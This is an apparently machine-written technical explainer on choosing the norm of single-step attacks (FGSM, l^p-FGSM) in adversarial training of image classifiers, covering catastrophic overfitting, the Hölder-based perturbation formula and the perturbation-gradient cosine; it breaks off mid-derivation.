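# Choosing the norm of a single-step attack in adversarial training

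## Adversarial training, single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes, harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm slightly alters the inputs to try to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered inputs. A norm, which is a measure of a vector's size, determines which alterations are small enough to be allowed. The form of the method that needs the least computation finds each alteration in a single step, and in this form the norm also determines the direction in which the input moves. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a classifier loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks within about one pass through the training data.

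### Perturbations and the input gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That gives 3,072 coordinates, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. An adversarial perturbation is a list of the same length that, when added to the image, causes the classifier to get it wrong, even though a person would hardly notice the change.

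Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small input changes adding up to a large change in the output. If a classifier's output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the output by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shifts of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%.

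Close to a given image, a deep network often behaves like a weighted sum, with the input gradient as the weights. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The input gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each coordinate of the image changes, with the network's own weights held fixed. A large positive entry means that a small increase in that colour value raises the loss quickly. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for ordinary training, computes the whole list in one forward and one backward pass.

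### Three ways to bound a perturbation

The l^p norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power p. The three most important of these norms are the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values; the l2 norm, which is Euclidean length; and the l-infinity norm, the limit as p grows, which is the largest absolute coordinate. Below, "length" always means the l2 norm. The perturbations whose norm is at most ε form a ball of radius ε.

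In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc, the l-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the l1 ball is a diamond, or a square rotated by 45 degrees. All three cross the axes at distance ε from the centre, and the diamond fits inside the disc, which fits inside the square. Under l1, the absolute changes to the two coordinates can add up to at most ε, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the other, whereas under l-infinity each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the other.

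The upright square reaches further because its corners lie √2 times ε from the centre. In d dimensions the factor is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The most common benchmark sets an l-infinity radius of 8/255, which lets each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, change by up to 8.

### Training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The aim is to find

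min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance the l-infinity ball of radius ε. The inner maximum is the attack: for this image and these weights, find the allowed perturbation that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the training: adjust the weights so that even the worst allowed perturbation does little. If the bracketed quantity were close to zero for every image, no perturbation in S could fool the network.

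In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, an attack searches for a δ that gives a high loss, and the optimizer then updates the weights as if x + δ were the training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and δ maximizes it. A typical network meets neither condition, though Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still lowered the adversarial loss steadily. Finding the inner maximum exactly is computationally intractable for networks of any substantial size, so every practical method approximates it, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they use.

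### One gradient or many

The cheapest approximation replaces the loss near x by a straight-line estimate. With g for the input gradient,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under an l-infinity limit each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the others, so one can maximize the sum term by term. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

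δ = ε · sign(g)

FGSM moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε, which raises the estimated loss by ε times the l1 norm of the gradient g. This step reaches the worst point in the ball if the gradient is constant throughout it, but may end far from that point if the loss curves inside the ball.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles curvature in the loss by taking many short steps. From a starting point in the ball, it computes the gradient, moves each coordinate by a small α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips any coordinate outside [−ε, ε] to the nearer end. It then repeats this from the new point. Because the search can stall at a poor local maximum, evaluators often run it from several random starting points and count an image as safe only if every run fails. PGD-50-10, for example, has 50 steps and 10 restarts. When Mądry and colleagues restarted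 PGD 100,000 times on single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, therefore usually means accuracy under PGD or a stronger attack.

Adversarial training with N-step PGD computes N + 1 gradients per weight update, one for each attack step and one for the update itself. FGSM training computes two, so an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes about as long as two epochs of ordinary training. Seven-step PGD computes eight, four times as many as FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured 25.36 seconds per epoch for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 104.94 seconds for seven-step PGD, a ratio of 4.1. Training to 45% robust accuracy took about six minutes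 with FGSM and more than seventeen with PGD. Hardware is faster now, but the per-epoch ratio still applies because it comes from the number of gradients.

For a long time it was unclear whether single-step adversarial training could produce a robust network. Goodfellow and colleagues had cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples, but they tested with the same attack they trained on. Mądry and colleagues tried FGSM training at larger radii and found no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues then showed that FGSM training could work if the step started from a random point in the ball. With a step of 10/255, this gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at radius 8/255, against 50.69% for seven-step training, which takes more computation. Without the random start, accuracy was 0.00%. They also studied how such runs fail and named the failure "catastrophic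 overfitting".

### A collapse in one epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed catastrophic overfitting when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM at radius 8/255. For most of the run, the average loss under PGD exceeded the average loss under FGSM by at most 5%, so the single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

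Networks trained this way classified about 85% of unaltered test images correctly, so an FGSM accuracy of 86.7% means that the training attack no longer lowered accuracy. From then on, the network was in effect training on non-adversarial images. The same architecture reached about 50% accuracy under PGD-50-10 when trained with ten-step PGD, so the task was not too hard for it.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden fall in robust accuracy against multi-step attacks while accuracy against the training attack stays high or rises. Overfitting normally means that a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, but this collapse appears on the training images too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) states explicitly that the network has overfitted to the attack. The straight-line estimate behind FGSM fails because the gradient now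 changes direction sharply within the ball, which researchers track as a fall in "gradient alignment". A full-sized step along the signs of the first gradient therefore no longer leads to high loss, while PGD still finds high-loss points because it recomputes the gradient as it goes.

The epoch at which the collapse happens varies. In the 2021 study, a similar network at the same radius collapsed around epoch 13. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saw it between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. In the run he plotted, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. He saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the drop took only about 75 batches, during which accuracy on unaltered images rose. Someone who watched only the training loss and the clean accuracy would have no reason to stop the run. Six years after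 the failure was named, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the field still lacked a systematic explanation of its cause.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Adversarial training can also fail more slowly, through robust overfitting, which is easily confused with catastrophic overfitting because the names are similar. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) introduced the term in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, where they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. The network was overfitting to the training images in the ordinary sense.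 It lost about eight percentage points over many epochs, whereas a collapse from catastrophic overfitting lowers robust accuracy by forty points in a single epoch.

A few steps of PGD on a single batch of training images are enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran FGSM training for the full schedule with a step of 10/255, it eventually collapsed despite the random start. With a step of 7/255 it did not collapse, but robust accuracy still drifted down from a best of 46.3% to 40.2%. A remedy for catastrophic overfitting should therefore not be blamed for a slow decline late in a long run, and early stopping to avoid that decline should not count as a cure for the collapse.

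### What the norm changes

FGSM is the single-step attack for the ℓ∞ norm only. If an image has two coordinates and an input gradient of (3, 1), the loss is three times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. Under a linear approximation of the loss, the best perturbation is the point in the norm ball furthest in the direction of the gradient. In the ℓ∞ ball, which is a square, that point is the corner (ε, ε), so FGSM changes both coordinates equally and discards the three-to-one ratio. In the ℓ2 ball, a disc, it is about (0.95ε, 0.32ε), which is the gradient rescaled to length ε. In the ℓ1 ball, a diamond, it is (ε, 0), which changes only the first coordinate. ℓp norms with p between 2 and infinity give perturbations between the rescaled gradient and the sign vector, using the same single gradient and practically the same amount of computation.

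Most reported collapses come from l-infinity training. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) started from this observation in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. On CIFAR-10, their l-infinity training collapsed at radius 8/255, while their l2 training stayed stable at radius 32/255. However, the two radii are not comparable. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates has an l2 length of 1.74, almost fourteen times the 0.13 that the l2 limit allowed. Rice and colleagues also saw only the slow decline in single-step l2 training at the larger radius of 128/255, or 0.50.

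Unlike the perturbations in the collapsing l-infinity runs, those in the stable l2 runs pointed along the gradient, and they were also several times shorter. Either difference might have kept the training stable.

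## Computing the single-step perturbation for a chosen norm

For any l^p norm, a single formula takes the input gradient g and gives the direction and length of the single-step perturbation that raises a linear loss the most.

### Maximizing a linear loss in an l^p ball

In the straight-line estimate of the loss, g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is the predicted gain from a perturbation δ. A single-step attack needs the δ that makes this gain as large as possible while its l^p norm, ‖δ‖_p, stays at or below ε. Hölder's inequality sets an upper limit:

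g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q

Here q is the dual exponent of p, the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. It is 1 for p = ∞, 4/3 for p = 4, and 2 for p = 2.

A short proof of the inequality also reveals which perturbation reaches the limit. Rescale both vectors so that ‖g‖_q = 1 and ‖δ‖_p = 1. By Young's inequality, each coordinate satisfies

|g_i| |δ_i| ≤ |δ_i|^p / p + |g_i|^q / q

with equality only when |δ_i|^p = |g_i|^q. Adding up the right-hand sides over all coordinates gives 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the predicted gain is at most 1. It equals 1 only if every coordinate has equality and every δ_i has the same sign as g_i. The size of each δ_i must then be |g_i|^(q/p), and q/p is the same number as q − 1. Undoing the rescaling gives

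δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

and a predicted gain of exactly ε‖g‖_q. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, no other perturbation in the ball does as well. Multiplying g by a positive constant leaves δ unchanged, so only the ratios between the gradient's coordinates matter.

The exponent follows from the norm limit, which requires the sum of |δ_i|^p to be at most ε^p. Enlarging δ_i slightly increases this sum in proportion to |δ_i|^(p−1) and increases the linearized loss in proportion to |g_i|. At the optimum, the ratio of these two rates is the same for every coordinate, since otherwise shrinking one coordinate and enlarging another would raise the loss further within the same limit. With p = 2, the sum grows at a rate proportional to |δ_i|, so the changes are proportional to the gradient. With a very large p, a coordinate adds almost nothing to the sum until it comes close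 to ε, where its contribution rises steeply, so most coordinates end up close to ε. With p = 1, the sum grows at the same rate however large δ_i is, so the whole perturbation goes to the coordinate with the steepest gradient.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived this formula with a Lagrange multiplier in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, writing the exponent as 1/(p − 1), which equals q − 1. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) also derived it, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, and used it for the individual steps of PGD under a general l^p norm. Mehouachi and Jabari built their training method, l^p-FGSM, on the formula ten years after Lyu, Huang and Liang published it.

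Lyu and colleagues also looked at what the formula implies for training. If the attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖_q, then training on the attacked images roughly minimizes

L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

so the attack's norm also determines which norm of the gradient the training penalizes. An l-infinity attack penalizes the gradient's l1 norm. Lyu and colleagues considered this penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions equally. They did not like the penalty for p = 1 either, since it acts only on the largest coordinate, and they preferred p = 2. On MNIST, their p = 2 training gave a test error of 0.78%, against 0.84% for Goodfellow and colleagues' l-infinity training. The difference is six digits out of 10,000, and the digits were unaltered. Their robustness tests used only random Gaussian noise, so these experiments from 2015 say little about which norm protects better against PGD.

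### One gradient under five norms

Suppose an image has four coordinates, its input gradient is g = (8, −2, 1, 1), and the radius is 1. For p = 4 the exponent q − 1 is 1/3, so the perturbation is proportional to the cube roots of the gradient's entries, which have sizes 2, 1.26, 1 and 1. The l4 norm of these cube roots is (16 + 2.52 + 1 + 1)^(1/4) = 2.128. Dividing by it and restoring the signs gives (0.940, −0.592, 0.470, 0.470). The predicted gain is 8 × 0.940 + 2 × 0.592 + 0.470 + 0.470, or 9.64. The same calculation for other norms gives:

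| p | q | Exponent q − 1 | Perturbation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 12 |
| 32 | 32/31 | 1/31 | (0.988, −0.945, 0.924, 0.924) | 11.64 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 1/3 | (0.940, −0.592, 0.470, 0.470) | 9.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (0.956, −0.239, 0.120, 0.120) | 8.37 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |

At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so every non-zero size becomes 1 and the formula reduces to FGSM. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is the gradient rescaled to length ε. For p between 1 and 2 the exponent is greater than 1, so the perturbation exaggerates the differences in size between the gradient's coordinates. At p = 1.5, for example, the exponent is 2, and the first coordinate moves 64 times as far as the third.

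As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and only the largest coordinate keeps a non-zero entry. If several coordinates tie for largest, every way of dividing the budget among them gives the same predicted gain. Roth and colleagues showed that the limit of the formula divides the budget equally.

At the same radius, the ball for a larger p contains the ball for a smaller one, so the predicted gain cannot decrease as p increases. The gains therefore cannot be used to rank the norms as attacks. In this example, the l-infinity perturbation is twice as long as the l2 perturbation and points further away from the gradient. The row for p = 32 is already close to FGSM, so p must be much lower than 32 for the perturbation to look very different.

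The l1 case is easy to get wrong in code. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, used to divide the gradient by its l1 norm. This gives a perturbation of the right size, but a user pointed out in a GitHub issue, *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, that putting the whole budget on the largest coordinate gives a higher gain. For the example gradient, the old step gains 70/12, or 5.83, while the correct one gains 8. The same user's GitHub pull request, *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, replaced the old step with the general formula for every p from 1 up, and the release notes for Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0* list the change. An attack that is weaker than its norm allows makes a network look more robust than it is, so l1 results from earlier versions of the library may be too favourable.

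The pull request also shows why other norms are harder to use in a multi-step attack. A single step from the original image lands exactly on the boundary of the ball, so it needs no correction. PGD has to project the image back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. For a general p, finding the nearest point in the ball takes an iterative search, which the pull request left for later. By default, the library uses a suboptimal projection instead.

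The formula also does not account for the range of valid colour values. Under l1 with a radius above 1, it would change one value by more than the entire range. An attack on real images then has to clip that value and can use the rest of the budget on other coordinates.

### Gradient coordinates near zero

Suppose the last coordinate of the example gradient is 0.01 instead of 1, and a small update to the network's weights changes it to −0.01. The loss hardly depends on the corresponding input coordinate before or after the update, but FGSM still flips the perturbation's entry from +ε to −ε, the same change it would make if the gradient coordinate went from 8 to −8.

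At p = 4, the entry's size relative to the largest entry is the cube root of 0.01/8, or about 11%, so the flip changes the perturbation much less. Under l2, the relative size is only about 0.1%. At p = 32, it is still 81%, so the step is almost as sensitive to the flip as FGSM.

Mehouachi and Jabari compare the size factor in the formula to a high-pass filter because, for large p, it is close to 1 for most coordinates and falls to 0 only where the gradient is near zero. For any finite p, an entry of the perturbation therefore passes continuously through zero when its gradient changes sign, while under l-infinity it jumps. The change is still steep near zero. At p = 4, making a gradient coordinate a thousand times smaller makes its entry only ten times smaller.

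An image with thousands of coordinates can have many such entries. If enough of them flip sign together, the FGSM perturbation changes direction considerably even though the gradient has barely changed. FGSM is still right to include them, because under an l-infinity limit their small gains take nothing away from the larger ones. A lower p makes the perturbation steadier but loses some of that gain, so the network trains against a weaker l-infinity attack.

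### When one step is exact

If the loss is linear in the input, the predicted gain equals the actual gain, and one step finds the worst perturbation for every l_p norm, not only l-infinity.

The same is true when the loss is not linear but always rises as one weighted sum of the inputs falls. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use this property in their analysis of logistic regression. Their classifier assigns an input to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum w·x. With y for the correct class, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which falls as the margin y w·x grows. The input gradient is always a positive multiple of −yw. The multiple varies from one input to another, but the formula depends only on the ratios between coordinates, so the best step is the same everywhere. An l-infinity attack of radius c lowers the margin by exactly c‖w‖₁,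 and the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖₁))

For another l^p norm, ‖w‖_q replaces ‖w‖₁. In a linear model with weights (8, −2, 1, 1) and a radius of 1, each attack lowers the margin by exactly the gain predicted in the table. PGD cannot lower the margin of a linear model more than the single step does, whatever the weights, so catastrophic overfitting cannot occur.

A single step is not always exact, even for a linear model. Lyu and colleagues give the example of linear regression with several outputs, where the loss is the length of the vector of prediction errors. Each output is linear in the input, but the direction of the error vector changes as the input moves. The direction of the gradient changes too, and the exact worst perturbation is difficult to find.

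Many deep networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the outputs of a ReLU network are linear in the input as long as no unit switches on or off. The loss still curves because it is a nonlinear function of those outputs. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were much more linear around the data than ordinarily trained ones. This is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, where the single step stayed close to PGD for most of the run.

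### The worst perturbation as a fixed point

The formula can also describe the worst perturbation for a curved loss, if the gradient comes from the right place. Write g(δ) for the input gradient at x + δ, and F_p(δ) for the perturbation that the formula gives for it:

F_p(δ)_i = ε · sign(g_i(δ)) · (|g_i(δ)| / ‖g(δ)‖_q)^(q−1)

The ordinary single step is F_p(0), which uses the gradient at the original image. Mehouachi and Jabari show that, under certain assumptions, the worst perturbation δ* satisfies

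δ* = F_p(δ*)

In other words, δ* is a fixed point of F_p, so applying the formula to the gradient at x + δ* gives δ*. The geometry is easiest to see under l2. If the loss has its maximum on the boundary of the ball, the gradient there must be perpendicular to the boundary, because otherwise moving along the boundary would raise the loss. Since the boundary is a sphere, the perturbation points in the same direction as the gradient at its endpoint.

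One can search for δ* by applying F_p repeatedly. Each application after the first uses the gradient at the point the previous one reached. Unlike a PGD step, each application starts again from the original image and goes straight to the boundary. Roth and colleagues had already derived such an iteration to measure how strongly a network amplifies input changes. They let the step size of projected gradient ascent grow without limit, so that only the newest gradient determined the next point. l^p-FGSM is a single-step attack because it stops after the first application.

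Repeating the formula does not always lead to δ*. For l2, convergence depends on

K = 2ε‖H‖ / ‖g‖₂

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and ‖H‖ is its largest spectral norm within the ball. The product ε‖H‖ bounds how much the gradient can change between the centre of the ball and any other point. If K is below 1, the gradient changes by less than half its original length.

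Mehouachi and Jabari prove that when K is below 1, each application of the formula multiplies the distance between any two points in the ball by at most K/(2 − K), which is also below 1. The iteration therefore converges to a unique fixed point, δ*, from any start in the ball. Because δ* has length ε, the single step lies within εK/(2 − K) of it. With K = 0.5, the first step is within ε/3 of δ* and the second within ε/9. As K approaches 1, the bound becomes too weak to be useful.

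The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The gradient's size can change a lot within the ball, which makes K large, without its direction changing. If the gradient has the same direction at the start and end of the l2 step, the single step is already a fixed point. This connects the formulation to gradient alignment, because the single step can end up far from any fixed point once alignment falls.

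Mehouachi and Jabari also assume that the loss is convex within the ball, meaning it curves upwards or is flat in every direction. A convex loss has its maximum on the boundary. They argue that training tends to produce this shape, because the Hessian is the sum of a part that never adds downward curvature and a part that shrinks with the network's prediction errors. In their plots, the loss around some CIFAR-10 training images looks more convex after ten epochs than after one. A few plotted images are weak evidence about a whole training set. Also, a network with 50% robust accuracy still makes many errors under attack, so the second part of the Hessian may not be small.

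Under l2, if K is below 1, the loss cannot have its maximum in the interior of the ball, even without the convexity assumption, because the gradient keeps more than half its length everywhere in the ball and so never reaches zero. The single step does not depend on convexity either, since the linear approximation leads to the same perturbation.

The guarantee is much weaker for p above 2. The power q − 1 is then below 1, so each entry of the perturbation changes infinitely fast as its gradient coordinate passes through zero. To get a bound, Mehouachi and Jabari assume that every coordinate of the gradient has absolute value above some minimum m everywhere on the boundary. With thousands of coordinates, some will usually be close to zero, so m has to be small, and the bound gets worse quickly as m shrinks. At p = 4, making m ten times smaller makes one of the bound's terms about 46 times larger.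 The bound also compares F_p(δ) only with F_p(0), whereas the l2 proof covers any two points. So for p above 2, the fixed-point equation is a useful description of the optimum, but there is little assurance that repeating the formula would find it.

### The stabilizing constant

l^p-FGSM adds a small constant s to the absolute value of every gradient coordinate, replacing |g_i| with |g_i| + s throughout the formula. This prevents division by zero if the whole gradient vanishes, and it limits how fast an entry's size can change. Mehouachi and Jabari used s = 10⁻¹² on ImageNet.

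It does not remove the jump in sign. An entry whose gradient crosses zero now switches between a small negative value and a small positive one, whose size depends on p. With the example gradient and s = 10⁻¹², these values are about 0.005% of the largest entry at p = 4 and 38% at p = 32.

A larger constant changes the direction of the perturbation. With s = 1, the sizes in the example go from (8, 2, 1, 1) to (9, 3, 2, 2), and at p = 4 the smallest entries rise from 50% to 61% of the largest. If s is much larger than every gradient coordinate, the sizes become nearly equal and the perturbation approaches FGSM's sign vector, scaled down to fit inside the l^p ball. Whether a constant is small enough therefore depends on the scale of the gradient. For example, averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images makes each image's gradient 128 times smaller than summing it does, so the same constant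 has a larger effect.

On CIFAR-10, Mehouachi and Jabari found a range of constants that made training more stable without lowering accuracy. Some of this benefit may have come from the change in the perturbation rather than from numerical stability. They contrast their constant with ZeroGrad, another single-step method that sets small gradient coordinates to zero and so removes the entries that the constant enlarges.

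TensorFlow's *nsl.lib.maximize_within_unit_norm*, which solves the same linear problem, uses a different safeguard that doesn't change the direction. It places a lower limit, 10⁻⁶ by default, on the norm in the denominator. This limit takes effect only when the whole gradient is close to zero, and the step is then shorter than the radius allows. Reproducing l^p-FGSM exactly still requires the constant on each coordinate, because it is part of the published algorithm.

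## Measuring the angle between the perturbation and the gradient

Changing the norm changes both the length and the direction of the single-step perturbation. The perturbation-gradient cosine measures only the direction. It is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the input gradient used to compute it, so it equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on the radius, and it can be calculated from the gradient that the attack already computes.

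### A formula for every norm

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Each entry of the single-step perturbation is sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) times a constant that is the same for every coordinate and cancels in the division. The dot product with g is then the sum of |g_i|^q, and the squared length of the perturbation is the sum of |g_i|^(2q−2). This gives

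cos θ_p = Σ|g_i|^q / ( ‖g‖₂ · √(Σ|g_i|^(2q−2)) )

Mehouachi and Jabari give this formula for p of at least 2, but the derivation works for every p above 1. At p = 2 both sums equal ‖g‖₂², and the cosine is 1. At p = ∞ the dual exponent q is 1, so the upper sum is the l1 norm and each non-zero coordinate adds 1 to the lower one. If none of the d coordinates is zero,

cos θ_∞ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The example gradient (8, −2, 1, 1) has an l1 norm of 12 and an l2 norm of √70, or 8.367. Under l-infinity, the cosine is 12 / (2 × 8.367) = 0.717, which is an angle of 44 degrees. For p = 4, the sum in the numerator is 16 + 2.52 + 1 + 1 = 20.52 and the sum in the denominator is 4 + 1.59 + 1 + 1 = 7.59. The cosine is therefore 20.52 / (√7.59 × 8.367) = 0.890, which is an angle of 27 degrees.

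The predicted gain of any perturbation is the gradient's length times the perturbation's length times this cosine. FGSM's larger gain in the example therefore comes entirely from its greater length. At equal length, its predicted gain would be 28% lower than that of the l2 step.

### PR1 as an effective number of coordinates

Mehouachi and Jabari write the l-infinity cosine in terms of a participation ratio:

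PR1 = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²  and  cos θ_∞ = √(PR1 / d)

If k coordinates have the same absolute value and the rest are negligible, PR1 is k, so it can serve as an effective number of coordinates. It ranges from 1, when only one coordinate is nonzero, to d, when all coordinates have the same absolute value. The example gradient has a PR1 of 144/70, or 2.06, so it is about as concentrated as a gradient with two equal coordinates and two negligible ones.

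The term "participation ratio" comes from quantum mechanics, where it measures how widely an electron spreads. The quantum version is (Σx_i²)² / Σx_i⁴, which gives the largest coordinates more weight. For the example gradient it is only 1.19. Both versions measure concentration, but only PR1 gives the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient.

A gradient whose coordinates are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero is a useful benchmark. The l-infinity cosine is the mean absolute value of the coordinates divided by their root mean square, which for a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80. So even a gradient with no unusual concentration is about 37 degrees from its sign vector. Its PR1 is about 64% of d, or 1,956 for a CIFAR-10 image. At a radius of 8/255, the FGSM perturbation has a length of 1.74 and moves such an image 1.39 along the gradient and 1.05 at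 right angles to it. The sideways movement has no effect if the loss is linear, but if the loss is curved, it can take the image to a point where the original gradient is no longer a good guide to how the loss changes.

In the formula with d, d must be the number of non-zero gradient coordinates, because FGSM leaves a coordinate unchanged when its gradient is exactly zero. For the gradient (8, 0, 0, 0), the FGSM step points exactly along the gradient, so the cosine is 1, but using d = 4 gives 0.5. If the three zeros become tiny non-zero numbers, FGSM moves all four coordinates by the full radius, and the cosine falls to about 0.5. PR1 stays close to 1 in both cases.

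Noise can also change PR1 greatly. Suppose one of 3,072 coordinates is 1 and the others are practically zero, so PR1 is about 1. Adding uniform random noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to every coordinate raises PR1 to about 243, because thousands of small entries add much more to the l1 norm than to the l2 norm. Mehouachi and Jabari prove more generally that, in high dimensions, uniform noise almost always raises PR1 once it exceeds enough of the small coordinates. Noise weaker than every coordinate slightly lowers the expected PR1. Their result covers noise added to the gradient itself. Noise added to the image, such as a random starting point, affects the gradient only through the network and may not have the same effect.

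### The same ratio in optimization and signal processing

Researchers used this ratio for other purposes well before it appeared in work on catastrophic overfitting. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, proposed ‖x‖₁² / ‖x‖₂² as a stable measure of how many coordinates of a signal matter. Counting the non-zero coordinates does not work for real signals, because their small entries are rarely exactly zero. The ratio never exceeds that count, and it changes little when a zero becomes a tiny number.

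In *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2015), Lopes placed the ratio in a family of entropy-based measures. Each measure uses the absolute values divided by their sum, and a parameter sets how much weight the large shares get. For the example gradient, a parameter of 0 gives the plain count, 4. In the limit at 1, the measure is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, here 2.67, and a parameter of 2 gives PR1, 2.06. The "effective number of coordinates" therefore depends on the measure, and it falls as the large coordinates get more weight.

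The Hoyer measure of sparsity rescales the same ratio to run from 0 for equal coordinates to 1 for a single non-zero one:

(√d − √PR1) / (√d − 1)

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) judged common measures by six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. The Hoyer measure failed only invariance under cloning, the requirement that repeating every entry of a vector leave its sparsity unchanged. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) still chose the Hoyer measure for images because the Gini index is slow to compute in high dimensions. Cloning matters when comparing gradients for images of different sizes. Repeating the example gradient's four entries doubles PR1 to 4.11 and lowers the Hoyer measure from 0.57 to 0.44, but leaves the l-infinity cosine at 0.717. The cosine and PR1/d are therefore safer for comparisons across image sizes.

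The closest precedent is in the training of network weights. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied an optimizer that updates each weight using only the sign of its gradient, which reduces the data that computers have to exchange when they train a network together. They defined the density of a vector as

‖v‖₁² / (d · ‖v‖₂²)

PR1/d is the square of the cosine between the l-infinity perturbation and the gradient. Measurements of PR1/d at every epoch of a CIFAR-10 training run showed that the gradients were dense.

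In *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) calculated the error from replacing a vector with its signs multiplied by its mean absolute value. The squared error, as a share of the vector's squared length, is 1 minus the density. The example gradient has a density of 0.514, so even the best multiple of its sign vector leaves a squared error of 49% of the squared length. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density of the vectors they compressed stayed above 0.13. That is high compared with the minimum of 1/d, but a density of 0.13 still means an angle of 69 degrees between a vector and its signs.

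A wide angle does not by itself make the sign direction a poor choice. Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, compared how much one step of each method is guaranteed to lower the loss. Their guarantee depends on the gradient and on two constants, L_∞ and L₂, which limit how fast the gradient can change when one measures the step by its l-infinity norm or by its length. In the notation used here, the sign step has the better guarantee when

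PR1 > L_∞ / L₂

The right-hand side lies between 1 and d and depends on the curvature of the loss. A concentrated gradient is a disadvantage for the sign step, but how much concentration is too much depends on that curvature. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the density to matrices, with singular values in place of coordinates.

These optimization results concern gradients with respect to a network's weights. The algebra also applies to input gradients, but the measured densities do not, because a network can have dense weight gradients while its loss depends on only a few pixels.

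### Why the angle grows with p

For p of at least 2, a lower p always brings the perturbation closer to the gradient or leaves the angle unchanged. Mehouachi and Jabari prove this by following the logarithm of the cosine as q changes. Let A(r) be the weighted average of ln|g_i| over the non-zero coordinates, with weights proportional to |g_i|^r. Differentiating the formula for the cosine gives

d(ln cos θ_p)/dq = A(q) − A(2q − 2)

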